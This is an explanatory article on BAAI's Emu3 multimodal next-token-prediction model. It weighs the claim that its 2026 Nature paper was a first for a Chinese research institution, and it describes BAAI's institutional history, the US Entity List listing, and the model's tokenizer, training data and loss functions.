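# Emu3 in Nature as a milestone for Chinese AI research institutions

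## The publication and the claim made for it

Emu3 is an AI model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) that reads and produces text, images and video. *Nature* published a paper about it, "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models", online on 28 January 2026 (29 January in Beijing). Peking University's *PKU Publishes 6 Papers in Top Journals within 48 Hours* (2026) lists it among six papers by the university's researchers that appeared in *Nature* and *Science* within two days. Some later accounts date the paper to February, including the introduction to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, an English translation of an interview about the work. That month, a claim spread in the Chinese press that the paper was the first of its kind from a Chinese research institution.

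BAAI is a non-profit institute set up in Beijing in November 2018, whose founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes, according to its own profile on a Tsinghua University careers page. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, is a professor at Peking University and was BAAI's first dean, as reported in Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018). *对话智源王仲远* (Dong 董, 2026), a report for the news site Ifeng, gives Wang Zhongyuan's title as 院长, which is usually translated as "president", though China Daily used "director" in 2024. The lead researcher, Xinlong Wang, founded BAAI's vision and multimodal research centre, according to Wang's own web page. *Emu3* (Wang, Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the first public paper on the model, lists Xinlong Wang as project lead, and Huang and Wang Zhongyuan among the senior leads.

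Jin Haotian (晋浩天, 2026) wrote in the national newspaper *Guangming Daily* that the Emu3 work pointed out a new direction for general-purpose AI. In the same article, *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙” 我科学家为人工智能打造“通用大脑”*, which the news site Huanqiu carried on 10 February, Jin added, in close translation, that this was also the first time an original large-model result led by a research institution of our country had appeared in *Nature*'s main journal. Jin did not attribute this second claim to anyone or name any earlier papers for comparison.

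### The technical terms

A neural network computes with numbers, so text has to be converted into numbers before a model can use it. The common method cuts text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own number. The word "unbelievable" might become three tokens, "un", "believ" and "able". Images can also be converted into tokens. A vision tokenizer, a network that turns images or video into tokens and back, replaces each small patch of a picture with a code from a fixed list. Emu3's tokenizer turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 4,096 codes. In Jin's article, Huang compares tokens to digital building blocks, since the model works only with tokens, whatever the original material was.

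Next-token prediction, also known as the autoregressive approach, means training a model to predict each token from those before it. Huang likened it to a game in which players take turns to continue a song lyric. In symbols, the model estimates

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the probability of the token in position *t* given everything earlier in the sequence. Suppose the sequence so far is "the cat sat on the" and the next word in the training text is "mat". The model has spread its probability over the whole vocabulary. If it gave "mat" 60 per cent, its penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5; if it gave "mat" only 5 per cent, the penalty is about 3. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters, over a vast number of such guesses, so as to bring the average penalty down. To produce something new, the model picks a token according to its own probabilities, adds it to the sequence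 and predicts again.

The tokens don't have to be words. After the caption "a red cup on a table", the next token can be the code for the first patch of a picture, followed by the codes for the remaining patches. The tokenizer then converts the codes back into pixels. The American company OpenAI trained its GPT models on next-word prediction from 2018 and released ChatGPT in 2022. Huang described this history to Jin as the precedent for Emu3. By 2022 the method had been shown to work for language, but its value for pictures and video was much less certain.

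A multimodal model works with more than one kind of data. For example, someone might show it a photograph of a bus timetable and ask when the next bus leaves. Other multimodal models draw a picture from a written description. The *Emu3* preprint opens by observing that, in 2024, diffusion models dominated image generation and compositional approaches dominated image understanding.

Diffusion models produce images or video by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, with the user's text guiding each step. During training, the developers add random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to remove it. Huang compared the physical idea to ink dispersing in water; the model runs that process backwards. Stable Diffusion is the best-known example. A diffusion model typically refines the whole picture together, whereas a model like Emu3, which uses next-token prediction, generates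 it one code after another.

A compositional approach joins a separately trained image encoder to a language model. The encoder is usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. In LLaVA, a well-known system of this type, CLIP converts a photograph of a dog into lists of numbers, a connecting layer translates those into a form the language model can process, and the language model answers the question "what breed is this?" This approach saves work because both main parts already exist. But LLaVA outputs only text, so it can't generate images.

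BAAI's team wanted to avoid both designs. In the interview that Geopolitechs translated, Huang granted that a specialised architecture can work quite well for a single problem with a single kind of data. The objection was that a system which needs a separate architecture for every kind of data should not be called general intelligence. The experiment tests how far next-token prediction alone can get on images and video, which can be interesting even to readers who reject this view of where the field should go.

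### Preprint and peer review

In September 2024, the Emu3 team released "Emu3: Next-Token Prediction is All You Need" as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. AI researchers routinely do this because a journal can take a year or more to publish a paper, and the field moves faster than that.

In peer review, a journal's editors send a manuscript to outside specialists, who look for errors and weak evidence and advise on whether to publish. The authors then usually have to revise. The *Emu3* preprint, for example, compared the model's pictures with those of rival models by having three people score the results for each of 100 prompts. A reviewer might reasonably ask for more prompts, or ask whether the scorers knew which model had made which picture. But reviewers seldom retrain a model of this size from scratch to see if the results come out the same.

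Because of such revisions, a preprint may not match the published article. The *Nature* paper has a different title from the 2024 preprint, and Huang told the interviewer that the paper includes tests on robotic manipulation, which are not in the preprint's main text.

### Six terms

The claim is true only if six terms all apply: "first", "large model", "led by", "Chinese mainland", "research institution" and "main journal". Most of these terms are vaguer than they look.

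"First" (首次) is a claim about every earlier paper, so a single counterexample disproves it. It is also the term that depends most on the rest of the claim, because each added condition excludes some possible counterexamples, and with enough conditions almost any paper could be called the first.

The claim therefore depends largely on the meaning of "large model" (大模型), the usual Chinese term for a big, general-purpose neural network trained on broad data. There is no agreed threshold for size or generality. The models behind ChatGPT qualify under any definition. A very big network that is trained only on weather records and only forecasts the weather qualifies if the criterion is size, but not if it is generality. An earlier *Nature* paper on such a network would be a counterexample only under the first criterion.

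"Led by" (主导) means more than taking part in the work but less than doing all of it. Papers do not name a leader, so readers infer one from the order of authors, their institutional addresses and who handles correspondence. In this case, the institutions' own publicity differs. Jin called the work a BAAI-led breakthrough. Peking University listed it among its own papers, credited it to Huang "and his team" at the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and did not mention BAAI in the summary. Huang holds a post at both institutions, so both descriptions can be honest, but someone counting papers by institution would credit BAAI under the first and Peking University under the second.

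Jin's sentence refers to "our country's research institutions" (我国科研机构) and does not use the word "mainland". In official Chinese usage, "our country" includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. That reading makes the claim stronger, because an earlier paper led from a Hong Kong university could disprove it. Limiting the claim to the Chinese mainland removes that risk and is probably closer to what most readers would understand. It doesn't settle whether to count a foreign company's laboratory in Beijing, which is on the mainland but is not, in the ordinary sense, one of the country's own institutions.

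The claim would be false without the term "research institution" (科研机构), because the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had already published a large-model paper in *Nature*, where it made the cover. It is less clear whether the term also excludes universities. Chinese writers often list "universities and research institutions" as separate categories, but in other contexts they use "research institution" for any organization that does research. Huang told the interviewer that BAAI sits somewhere between universities and companies. If the term excludes both, fairly few organizations could have achieved this before BAAI.

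The "main journal" (正刊) is *Nature* itself, the weekly founded in 1869. This is the only one of the six terms that anyone can check by looking at the top of the page. *Nature*'s publisher also owns many other journals with "Nature" in their names, such as *Nature Communications* and *Nature Machine Intelligence*. These have their own editors and acceptance standards, so an earlier large-model paper in one of them does not count against the claim.

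Whether the claim is true and whether the publication is important are separate questions. Checking earlier *Nature* papers against the six terms can settle the first, apart from disputes over wording. It can't settle the second, because a paper can be first only because its category is narrow, and a later paper in the same category can be the one that changes the field. Wang Zhongyuan told reporters, including Dong, that the publication represented the academic world's endorsement of BAAI's technical route, and Huang told Jin that the result confirmed that the generative approach to AI applies universally. Both statements are about importance, and supporting them requires evidence from the model's performance and from what other researchers did with the idea, whether or not Emu3 was the first such paper.

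Jin also uses the word "original" (原创), a claim about how much of the idea was BAAI's own. Wang, Zhang and colleagues themselves cite CM3Leon and Chameleon, earlier models trained on mixed sequences of image and text tokens.

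## What kind of institution BAAI is

The claim about Emu3 covers only "research institutions", which excludes companies such as DeepSeek. In China, a research institution is usually a university institute, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or a state laboratory. BAAI is a newer kind. Local government set it up, universities lend it many of its researchers, and founders of several of China's best-known AI companies once worked on its projects.

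### Founding, legal form and money

The Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission launched BAAI with Haidian District, home to Peking University, Tsinghua University and much of the city's technology industry, according to a 2021 page of the Beijing Municipal Government. *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country’s adoption* (Jiang, 2024) also names the national science ministry as a backer. In 2019 the news site Huanqiu listed the two universities and the companies Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan among BAAI's members. The site described BAAI as a "new-type R&D institution" (新型研发机构), the next one Beijing had focused on after its centres for brain science and quantum information.

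China's Ministry of Science and Technology defines a "new-type R&D institution" in its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019), which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated. It is an independent legal body that mainly does research, technological innovation and R&D services, draws on more than one kind of investor, and hires and manages people more as a company would. The term is a policy label that covers quite different legal forms, since such a body can register as a public institution (事业单位), an enterprise, or a privately run non-enterprise unit (民办非企业), which is roughly a non-profit organisation.

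The label gives an institution considerable freedom in management. A board that includes funders and outside experts chooses the president, who runs the institution and answers to the board. The institution picks its own research topics, recruits openly and pays market salaries. It can also give researchers shares or part of the income from their inventions. Local governments can pay for equipment, staff housing and running costs, but a non-profit institution can't pay dividends to its funders. The ministry also wants a Communist Party organisation inside each institution to carry out the Party's leadership, so the looser rules on staff and money don't make the institution politically independent.

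In a March 2025 statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, BAAI called itself "a private non-profit scientific research institution". Jiang called it state-backed in the October 2024 article *Beijing AI academy launches new multimodal model in ‘largest tech contribution’*. Both descriptions can be right, because "private" most likely refers to BAAI's registration as a non-enterprise unit, which is weak evidence of where its money comes from. At BAAI's June 2026 conference, Huang said the institute had been lucky in its timing and that Beijing had given it a free system and ten years of stable support, as Dong reported.

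In 2019, Huang said BAAI was working under Beijing's 2018 trial measures for building "world-class" new-type R&D institutions, according to Huanqiu. By 2026 the city had ten such institutions, in fields from quantum technology to brain science, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026). They get long-term funding and more say over how to spend it, and the city evaluates them against milestones over long cycles.

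Few detailed public figures exist on BAAI's budget. The clearest early one is for the "BAAI scholars", its scheme for outside researchers. According to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019), the institute planned to support 100 scientists each year until 2021, giving each more than 500,000 yuan (about 74,800 US dollars) a year. *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, gave the total as 300 scholars over three years. If BAAI had paid all 300 at once, the scheme would have cost at least 150 million yuan a year.

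It probably never reached that size. In 2021 the municipal government counted 94 part-time scholars in a research team of more than 260, which also included over 160 full-time researchers and engineers. According to the same page, BAAI "assisted" in publishing more than 1,470 papers in three years. That is a lot for 160 full-time staff, and the word "assisted" suggests that many of the papers came from scholars working at their own universities. BAAI was therefore partly a funder of other people's research in its early years. For Emu3, it had a large team work on one system.

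BAAI's leadership has included both academics and people from industry since it was founded. When Huang was dean, Zhang Hongjiang, a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, was chairman. Wang Zhongyuan, the current president, is a former manager at the internet companies Meituan and Kuaishou.

BAAI also aimed, within its first decade, to become one of the world's top three AI research institutions and produce more than three results with "huge international influence". That decade ends in 2028, as do the ten years of support that Huang mentioned. A paper in *Nature* is useful evidence for an institute facing that deadline, though such papers are not rare in Beijing. The municipal government counted over 340 papers by the city's teams in *Cell*, *Nature*, *Science* and other top journals in 2025.

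### Universities, state institutes and company labs

BAAI has its own legal identity and board, whereas a university institute is part of its university. Under Peking University's 2018 rules, for example, a research institute is an academic unit that the university approves and that bears the university's name. BAAI's separation from universities is much less clear for individual researchers, because its part-time scholars kept their posts elsewhere. The science ministry's document provides for this arrangement, with contracts between the two employers.

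The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a national organisation with more than a hundred institutes. Such institutes, like most Chinese universities, are usually public institutions, which government departments create and lead. They are clearly research institutions, so they are the most obvious competitors for the title that the press gave BAAI. One of them, the Institute of Automation in Beijing, released Zidong Taichu, a large model for text, images and sound, in 2021, so BAAI was not the only institute in the city that wanted to build multimodal models.

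State laboratories are harder to tell apart from BAAI. *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*, from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describes a network of large, government-funded laboratories for strategic research, including Zhejiang Lab. In principle, the government gives a state laboratory its tasks, whereas a new-type institution chooses its own. But the network described also includes the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, one of the new-type institutions that the city set up before BAAI. In 2019, ChinAI's contributor also discussed BAAI alongside Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, as two efforts by local governments to carry out the national AI plan. Classifying these institutions by their funding tends to put them all in one group.

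A company lab has owners who eventually expect a product or a return. BAAI has no owners to pay, and it gives many of its models away. By June 2026 it had released more than 200 open models, with over a billion downloads in total, according to *2026北京智源大会开幕* (Leiphone 雷峰网, 2026). DeepSeek, which answers to its owners, also releases its models, so the better way to distinguish BAAI from a company is by whom it has to satisfy. BAAI answers to a board and, in practice, to the city that provides much of its funding.

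BAAI therefore counts as a research institution even in the narrow sense that excludes universities and companies. But some of its competitors in that small group weren't trying to build the same thing. CSET found that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), for example, had deliberately stayed out of very large language models. BIGAI works on what it calls "small data, big task" research, drawing on ideas from brain science. Being first would mean more if the category included universities, which have many more researchers and a much longer record in *Nature*.

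### From WuDao to Wujie

In 2020, BAAI brought together more than a hundred people to work on large models, according to a speech by Huang that Dong reported. OpenAI had published GPT-3 that May, so there was already good evidence that very large language models were worth building, but BAAI was still early by Chinese standards. It called the project WuDao (悟道, roughly "awakening to the Way"). Jiang describes WuDao 1, from 2021, as China's first large language model.

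WuDao 2.0 followed in June 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. BAAI's researchers said they had broken the size record set by Google's Switch Transformer in January, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. The comparison with GPT-3 favors WuDao because WuDao 2.0 was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a small part of the network for each token, while GPT-3 uses all of it. The training data came to 4.9 terabytes of text and images. One of the project's models, CogView, generated pictures by predicting their tokens, three years before Emu3.

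WuDao probably had its greatest effect through the people who worked on it. Dong names three of them, who are now among the best-known figures in Chinese AI:

- Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua and at the time BAAI's deputy head for academic matters, is a founder of Zhipu, which has since listed on the stock market.
- Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, in 2023.
- Liu Zhiyuan, also of Tsinghua, co-founded ModelBest in 2022.

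Dong says all three founders started their companies with what they had learned on WuDao. This fits Moonshot and ModelBest, but Zhipu grew out of Tang's laboratory at Tsinghua in 2019, before WuDao began. Zhipu and BAAI shared people and work, but BAAI can't claim to have created the company. All three founders also had ties to Tsinghua, so the university deserves some of the credit that now goes to the institute.

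*专访智源王仲远*, a Jiemian News (界面新闻, 2026) interview with Wang Zhongyuan, adds a fourth company, the robot maker Galbot, whose founder, Wang He of Peking University, led a BAAI research centre on AI for robots. Other supposed links are weaker. *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (The Wire China, 2025) includes a photograph of a panel at BAAI's 2024 conference, with the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot, ModelBest and Baichuan beside Wang Zhongyuan. But Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, made his name at the search company Sogou, and a place on the panel doesn't show that Baichuan came out of BAAI.

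BAAI's newer models belong to a series called Wujie (悟界), whose second character means "world" or "realm". Wang Zhongyuan told Jiemian News that the series came out in 2025, although Leiphone dates it to the 2024 conference. The 2024 preprint uses only the name Emu3, so the series name was probably added later. Besides the Emu models, the series includes Brainμ, which works on recordings of brain activity, OpenComplex, which predicts protein structures for drug research, and RoboBrain for robots. The latest addition is Physis, an early attempt at a world model (a model that predicts how a physical scene will change).

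In the same interview, Wang said that BAAI no longer does research on language-only models. It had finished exploring them two years earlier, he said, and had handed the work to companies such as Zhipu, Moonshot and ModelBest. Multimodal models had been the focus since then, and world models would be next. He told Dong's group of reporters that the technical approach to multimodal models was likewise now more or less worked out, and that the rest was for industry to do.

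It may be generous to say that BAAI "handed over" language models, because it would have struggled to keep up even if it had wanted to stay. By 2024, the start-ups and the big internet companies had far more money for language models than BAAI did, and some of WuDao's leading researchers were running the start-ups. Moving to multimodal models was still a sensible decision for a small institute, since there was room for it in that field in early 2024.

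### The US Entity List

On 25 March 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added BAAI to the Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to supply it with American-controlled items. The bureau listed 80 organisations from several countries that day, according to its *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). It had listed Zhipu two months earlier.

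The reasons are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the legal text of the decision. The bureau accuses BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring, and trying to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernisation. It also accuses them of developing large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. It does not specify which of them did what. Their listed addresses are on the same floor of the same building.

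The legal standard is reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that an organisation acts against US security or foreign policy interests. The rule doesn't set out those facts for BAAI, so an outsider can't judge them. A committee of several government departments can add a name by majority vote, but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

BAAI said that the decision had no factual basis and asked Washington to withdraw it. It added that its research is open to the public and that it takes part in international discussions on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). The openness is real, but it only partly answers the accusation, because an army can download an open model like anyone else, and an institute that publishes most of its work could still do some of it for the military. The public record does not support the accusation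 or a confident denial of it.

The listing restricts what BAAI can buy. Anyone supplying it with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the bureau refuses by default. Another provision extends this requirement to some products made abroad with American technology, such as certain chips from factories in Taiwan. The listing is a problem mainly because BAAI needs processors to train models. Its FlagOS software is useful to anyone with restricted access to processors because, according to Leiphone, it lets the same model run on 32 chips from 18 manufacturers.

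The listing doesn't stop BAAI from publishing in a journal. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers, and doesn't mention papers. The wider export regulations also exclude published information and manuscripts submitted to a journal's editors and reviewers. In any case, the listing restricts what is sent to BAAI, and a submission goes from BAAI to the journal. *Nature* published the Emu3 paper ten months after the listing.

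The listing cannot have held back the original model either. Huang said in an interview translated by Geopolitechs that the work in the *Nature* paper dated from 2024, and the preprint appeared six months before the listing. BAAI was still subject to the broader American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022.

The listing's effect on contacts between people is harder to measure. The Wire China expected it to hinder international cooperation on the risks of AI, and an American university might well become more cautious about a joint project. But Whitfield Diffie, the American co-inventor of public-key cryptography, still attended BAAI's conference in person in June 2026, and Leiphone's list of participating organisations includes Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT.

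### Huang's case for an institute in the middle

In the interview that Geopolitechs translated, Huang also explained what he thinks an institute like BAAI is for. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. In engineering, no one can settle by persuasion whether a technical route works. Someone has to build the system and see.
2. Building it takes a team, money and time. A university professor has to find the money first, which can take a year, and by then the field may have moved on.
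3. Companies generally won't invest heavily in a route that is still a belief. They prefer to take what others have shown to work and turn it into products.
4. BAAI has fairly stable funds and teams, so once its researchers agree on a route, they can start building.

Institutes of this kind should therefore test the unproven routes. If one works, Huang expects companies to invest much larger sums in it.

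Emu3 is the natural test case. In February 2024, BAAI decided to assign about 50 people to the model to find out how far next-token prediction could go with images and video. This was a gamble because diffusion had the stronger results at the time. That same month, OpenAI unveiled Sora, a diffusion model that could generate video clips up to a minute long.

BAAI's speed and staffing support Huang's point about universities. BAAI presented Emu3 at its conference in June, according to Jiang, and released the preprint in September, seven months after the decision. A professor who needed a year to raise the money would still have been raising it in September. Few university laboratories could have moved 50 people onto one project. That was a large commitment even for BAAI, if its full-time research staff was still close to the roughly 160 it had in 2021.

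Huang's claim about companies is weaker. He calls the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, indispensable to the approach, and researchers at Google invented it in 2017. Companies had also paid for earlier work on the approach BAAI chose. OpenAI's first DALL-E generated pictures by predicting image tokens in 2021. Google's VideoPoet did much the same for video in 2023, and Meta developed CM3Leon and Chameleon. In April 2024, researchers from Peking University and ByteDance, one of the companies BAAI had brought together at the start, published VAR, an image generator that predicts a picture at successively finer scales. A company and a university could evidently test an unproven idea without an institute in between.

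Huang did say "generally", and a milder version of the claim is easier to defend. OpenAI switched its image generator to diffusion in 2022, when diffusion was producing better images. A company with customers has good reason to drop a method that has fallen behind, even if it might eventually prove better. An institute with ten years of support can more easily persist with it. OpenAI's history also gives Huang's claim a little support, because OpenAI was still a non-profit when it trained the first GPT model in 2018, the year he regards as the turning point.

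BAAI's two big projects support different parts of his argument. After WuDao, companies took over and invested far more, as he predicts, but GPT-3 had already shown that the route worked. With Emu3, BAAI took a much less certain route, but it is not yet clear whether companies will follow. A project that took an uncertain route and then drew companies in would be stronger evidence for his argument than either.

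The difference in resources also limits what an institute like BAAI can find out. Meta alone spent about 39 billion dollars on capital investment in 2024, and its largest Chameleon model had 34 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for Emu3. If a method works at 8 billion parameters, others can try it at a larger scale. But if it fails, BAAI can't easily find out whether the method is wrong or the model is just too small. Wang told Jiemian News that the current world-model team isn't especially large but has enough for the research stage, and that it would expand later, with real products.

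Finally, the argument depends on the institute choosing its routes well. Wang said that the core researchers meet at least twice a year to discuss where AI is going, and that outside experts contribute through the annual conference. Some decisions are much quicker, though. Dong describes a boxed lunch in early 2026 at which a young researcher, Chen Boyuan, drew a model design on a whiteboard, and Wang and the others decided almost on the spot to build it. Chen, who was 22, now heads one of BAAI's research centres. A grant committee would have taken months over such a proposal, but might have spotted a flaw. Wang told Jiemian News that BAAI's judgements won't all be right, and that bearing the cost of failed research is part of a research institution's job.

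## What Emu3 is and what it achieved

In February 2024, BAAI assigned roughly 50 people to Emu3. They had to build two networks, the vision tokenizer and a transformer that does all the predicting. The September 2024 preprint, *Emu3*, and the files BAAI released with it give the fullest public account of both. The figures here are from 2024, and the *Nature* article may differ in places.

### From pixels to tokens

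The tokenizer consists of an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder reduces each block of 8 by 8 pixels to four numbers. It then finds the closest match in the codebook, a fixed list of 32,768 entries of four numbers each, and outputs only the position of that match, which is the token. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 64 rows of 64 blocks, so it becomes 4,096 tokens. To reconstruct the picture, the decoder looks up the entry for each token and fills in the pixels, taking neighbouring blocks into account so that the joins don't show.

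This discards much of the picture's data. An uncompressed picture of that size takes up 786,432 bytes, with one byte each for red, green and blue in every pixel. Each token carries 15 bits, since 32,768 is 2 to the power of 15, so the 4,096 tokens take up 7,680 bytes, about a hundredth of the original.

Successive video frames usually look similar, so the tokenizer encodes four at once and uses the same 4,096 tokens for the group as for a single image. BAAI started with the published weights of SBER-MoVQGAN, an image tokenizer from the Russian company Sber, and added to both the encoder and the decoder layers that work across time.

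The team trained the tokenizer on two public collections, one of high-resolution images and one of videos. The training penalised differences between the original and the reconstruction, pixel by pixel and in a measure closer to human perception. The team also trained a second network to distinguish real pictures from reconstructed ones, which pushed the decoder towards sharper results. Another penalty kept the encoder's output close to the codebook entries.

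BAAI tested the tokenizer on 3,172 videos from the stock site Pexels. At 512 by 512 pixels, the reconstructions scored 22.7 decibels on a standard measure of fidelity, equivalent to a typical error of about 19 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. That is good enough for a face or a landscape, but fine texture and small lettering lose clarity. The transformer doesn't receive the original pixels, so Emu3 can't read print that the tokenizer has blurred or generate detail that the decoder can't reproduce.

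### One vocabulary, one transformer

Emu3 uses a single vocabulary of 184,622 entries for text and images. Of these, 32,768 are visual codes and 151,854 are pieces of text and special markers. BAAI took the text part from Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. In the configuration file that BAAI (2024) published with the image model, token number 151,853 marks the end of an image, and the visual codes come after it.

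The transformer closely follows Llama 2, a language model from Meta. It has 32 layers, and in each one every token can draw on information from the tokens before it. The main change was to enlarge the vocabulary to include the visual codes. For each vocabulary entry, the model learns 4,096 numbers for reading the token and another 4,096 for predicting it. The visual codes therefore account for about 270 million parameters, around 3 per cent of the roughly 8.5 billion implied by the released files. The preprint rounds this total to 8 billion.

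Emu3 is in effect a language model with a larger vocabulary. This is useful in practice because engineers have spent years making language models fast and cheap to train, and most of that work carries over. Wang Zhongyuan made this point to Science and Technology Daily when BAAI formally launched the model on 21 October 2024. The newspaper's report also quotes the hope that infrastructure for multimodal AI could converge on a single technical route.

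The training material also had to look like text, so BAAI wrote each example as a kind of document, with a caption first, then a plain-text note giving the picture's resolution, and then the visual codes. For a video, the note also gives the frame rate and duration. Special markers show where the picture starts and ends, and where each row of codes and each frame ends. In part of the data, BAAI moved the caption to the end, so the same training method teaches the model to describe pictures as well as draw them from captions.

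### The training data

BAAI trained the transformer from scratch, whereas most multimodal models of the time started from an already trained language model. The text came from the Chinese and English collection BAAI had assembled for Aquila, its earlier language model. The pictures came from the open web, other AI systems and BAAI's own collection. The team dropped pictures smaller than 512 by 512 pixels and filtered the rest by an automatic score for aesthetic appeal. It kept some low-scoring pictures that were colourful and had little text, because a model trained only on attractive photographs would do badly on ordinary ones. It also added millions of charts, tables and pages of text so that the model could learn to read them.

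The team split the video footage into single scenes and removed clips with a lot of on-screen text. It also measured how much the pixels moved between frames and discarded clips with hardly any motion or too much.

Most images on the web have poor captions or none. BAAI used OpenAI's GPT-4V to write about a million detailed captions, trained its own earlier model, Emu2, on them, and used that model to caption the remaining images. It then trained the captioner further on descriptions of video and used that version to caption the video clips.

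The preprint's abstract describes Emu3 as "eliminating the need for diffusion or compositional architectures". The finished model contains neither, but BAAI trained it on material that older methods had helped to select and label. The aesthetic predictor works on CLIP's description of a picture, Emu2 has a CLIP-type image encoder, and many of the AI-generated pictures presumably came from diffusion models. This isn't a particular fault of Emu3, since nearly every image model of the period did the same, but the experiment doesn't show that a laboratory could have reached these results if CLIP and diffusion had never existed.

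The preprint gives no total for the number of images, videos or tokens. *Emu3.5* (2025), BAAI's paper on the next model in the series, reports that its captioned data came to about 500 million images and 30 million videos, mainly from the Emu3 collection. If Emu3 was trained on that many images, once each, they would have amounted to about two trillion tokens. This is only a rough guide, since BAAI may have added or removed material between the two models.

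### The loss and the two stages of training

The penalty that training tries to reduce is called the loss. For a sequence of *T* tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_t \text{ is a text token} \\ 0.5 & \text{if } x_t \text{ is a visual token} \end{cases}$$

Apart from the weights *w*, this is the ordinary loss of a language model. If the model gives the correct visual code a probability of 5 per cent, the loss for that code is about 1.5, half the loss for a word at the same probability.

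BAAI halved the weight of visual tokens because there are so many of them. In an example with a 100-token caption, the picture accounts for 4,096 of the 4,196 tokens, or 98 per cent. After the halving, it still carries 95 per cent of the total weight. The adjustment is therefore mild within a single example, and the balance between language and vision probably depended more on how much plain text BAAI mixed in, a proportion the preprint doesn't give. The weight evidently worked well enough, since BAAI kept it at 0.5 for Emu3.5.

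BAAI trained Emu3 in two stages. The first used only text and pictures, in sequences of up to 5,120 tokens, enough for one picture and a long caption. The second added video and lengthened the sequences to 131,072 tokens. This order saves money because long sequences are expensive to train on, and the model can learn what things look like from still pictures before learning how they move.

### Counting the tokens in a picture and a clip

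Emu3 can take into account up to 131,072 tokens at once, a limit called its context window. The preprint's figures show how much of that window a short video uses.

BAAI's code represents a 512 by 512 picture with 4,096 visual tokens, plus a marker at the end of each of the 64 rows of tokens and another at the end of the picture, for a total of 4,161. That is about as many tokens as a 3,000-word article.

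A clip of five seconds at 24 frames per second has 120 frames. The tokenizer takes them four at a time, so there are 30 groups, and

$$30 \times 4{,}096 = 122{,}880 \text{ tokens}.$$

The clip fits in the window with 8,192 tokens to spare. If each group of frames uses the same row and frame markers as a picture, those markers take up another 1,950 tokens, leaving about 6,200 for the caption and the other markers. A sixth second would not fit. Without the compression in time, the clip would need 491,520 tokens, nearly four times the window's capacity.

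This explains why Emu3 natively makes five-second clips. BAAI got around this limit by having the model take the last part of a video as context, predict what comes next, and repeat. According to the preprint, videos can be "infinitely extended" this way, but the longest successful extension it reports is eight new seconds generated from two seconds of existing video. Each round uses only the footage still in the context window, so the model can lose information about anything that left the frame earlier.

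The token counts also explain why generation is slow. A language model that answers a question in 200 words makes fewer than 300 predictions, one after another, while Emu3 makes over 4,000 for a small picture and more than 120,000 for a clip. Within weeks of the preprint, a commenter on Hugging Face's page for *Emu3* asked whether the model could predict all the tokens at once. BAAI later addressed the slow generation in Emu3.5, which needs a quarter as many tokens for the same picture and can predict them in parallel.

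### Tuning for pictures, preferences and questions

After the main training, BAAI tuned one copy of the model to make pictures and video and another to answer questions.

For the first copy, the team continued training on selected high-quality material and counted only the errors on visual tokens. It also raised the picture size from 512 to 720 pixels, which roughly doubled the number of visual tokens in a square picture to 8,100.

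The team then trained a further version, Emu3-DPO, on human preferences. For each prompt, the model made eight to ten pictures, and three people scored them for appearance and for how well they matched the prompt. BAAI kept the best picture, *x*⁺, and the worst, *x*⁻, and applied a method called direct preference optimisation, whose standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \ln \frac{p(x^{+}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{+}\mid c)} - \ln \frac{p(x^{-}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{-}\mid c)} \right] \right).$$

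Here *c* is the prompt, *p* is the model in training and *p*~ref~ is a frozen copy of it from before this step. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely than the frozen copy to make the better picture and less likely to make the worse one. Researchers developed this method for language models, and it needs the probability of a whole output. For a next-token model, this can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens, but it is much harder to calculate for a diffusion model. BAAI also added the ordinary next-token loss so that the model would not drift too far.

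The team trained the second copy first on pictures followed by text, ignoring errors on the visual tokens, and then on questions and answers about pictures.

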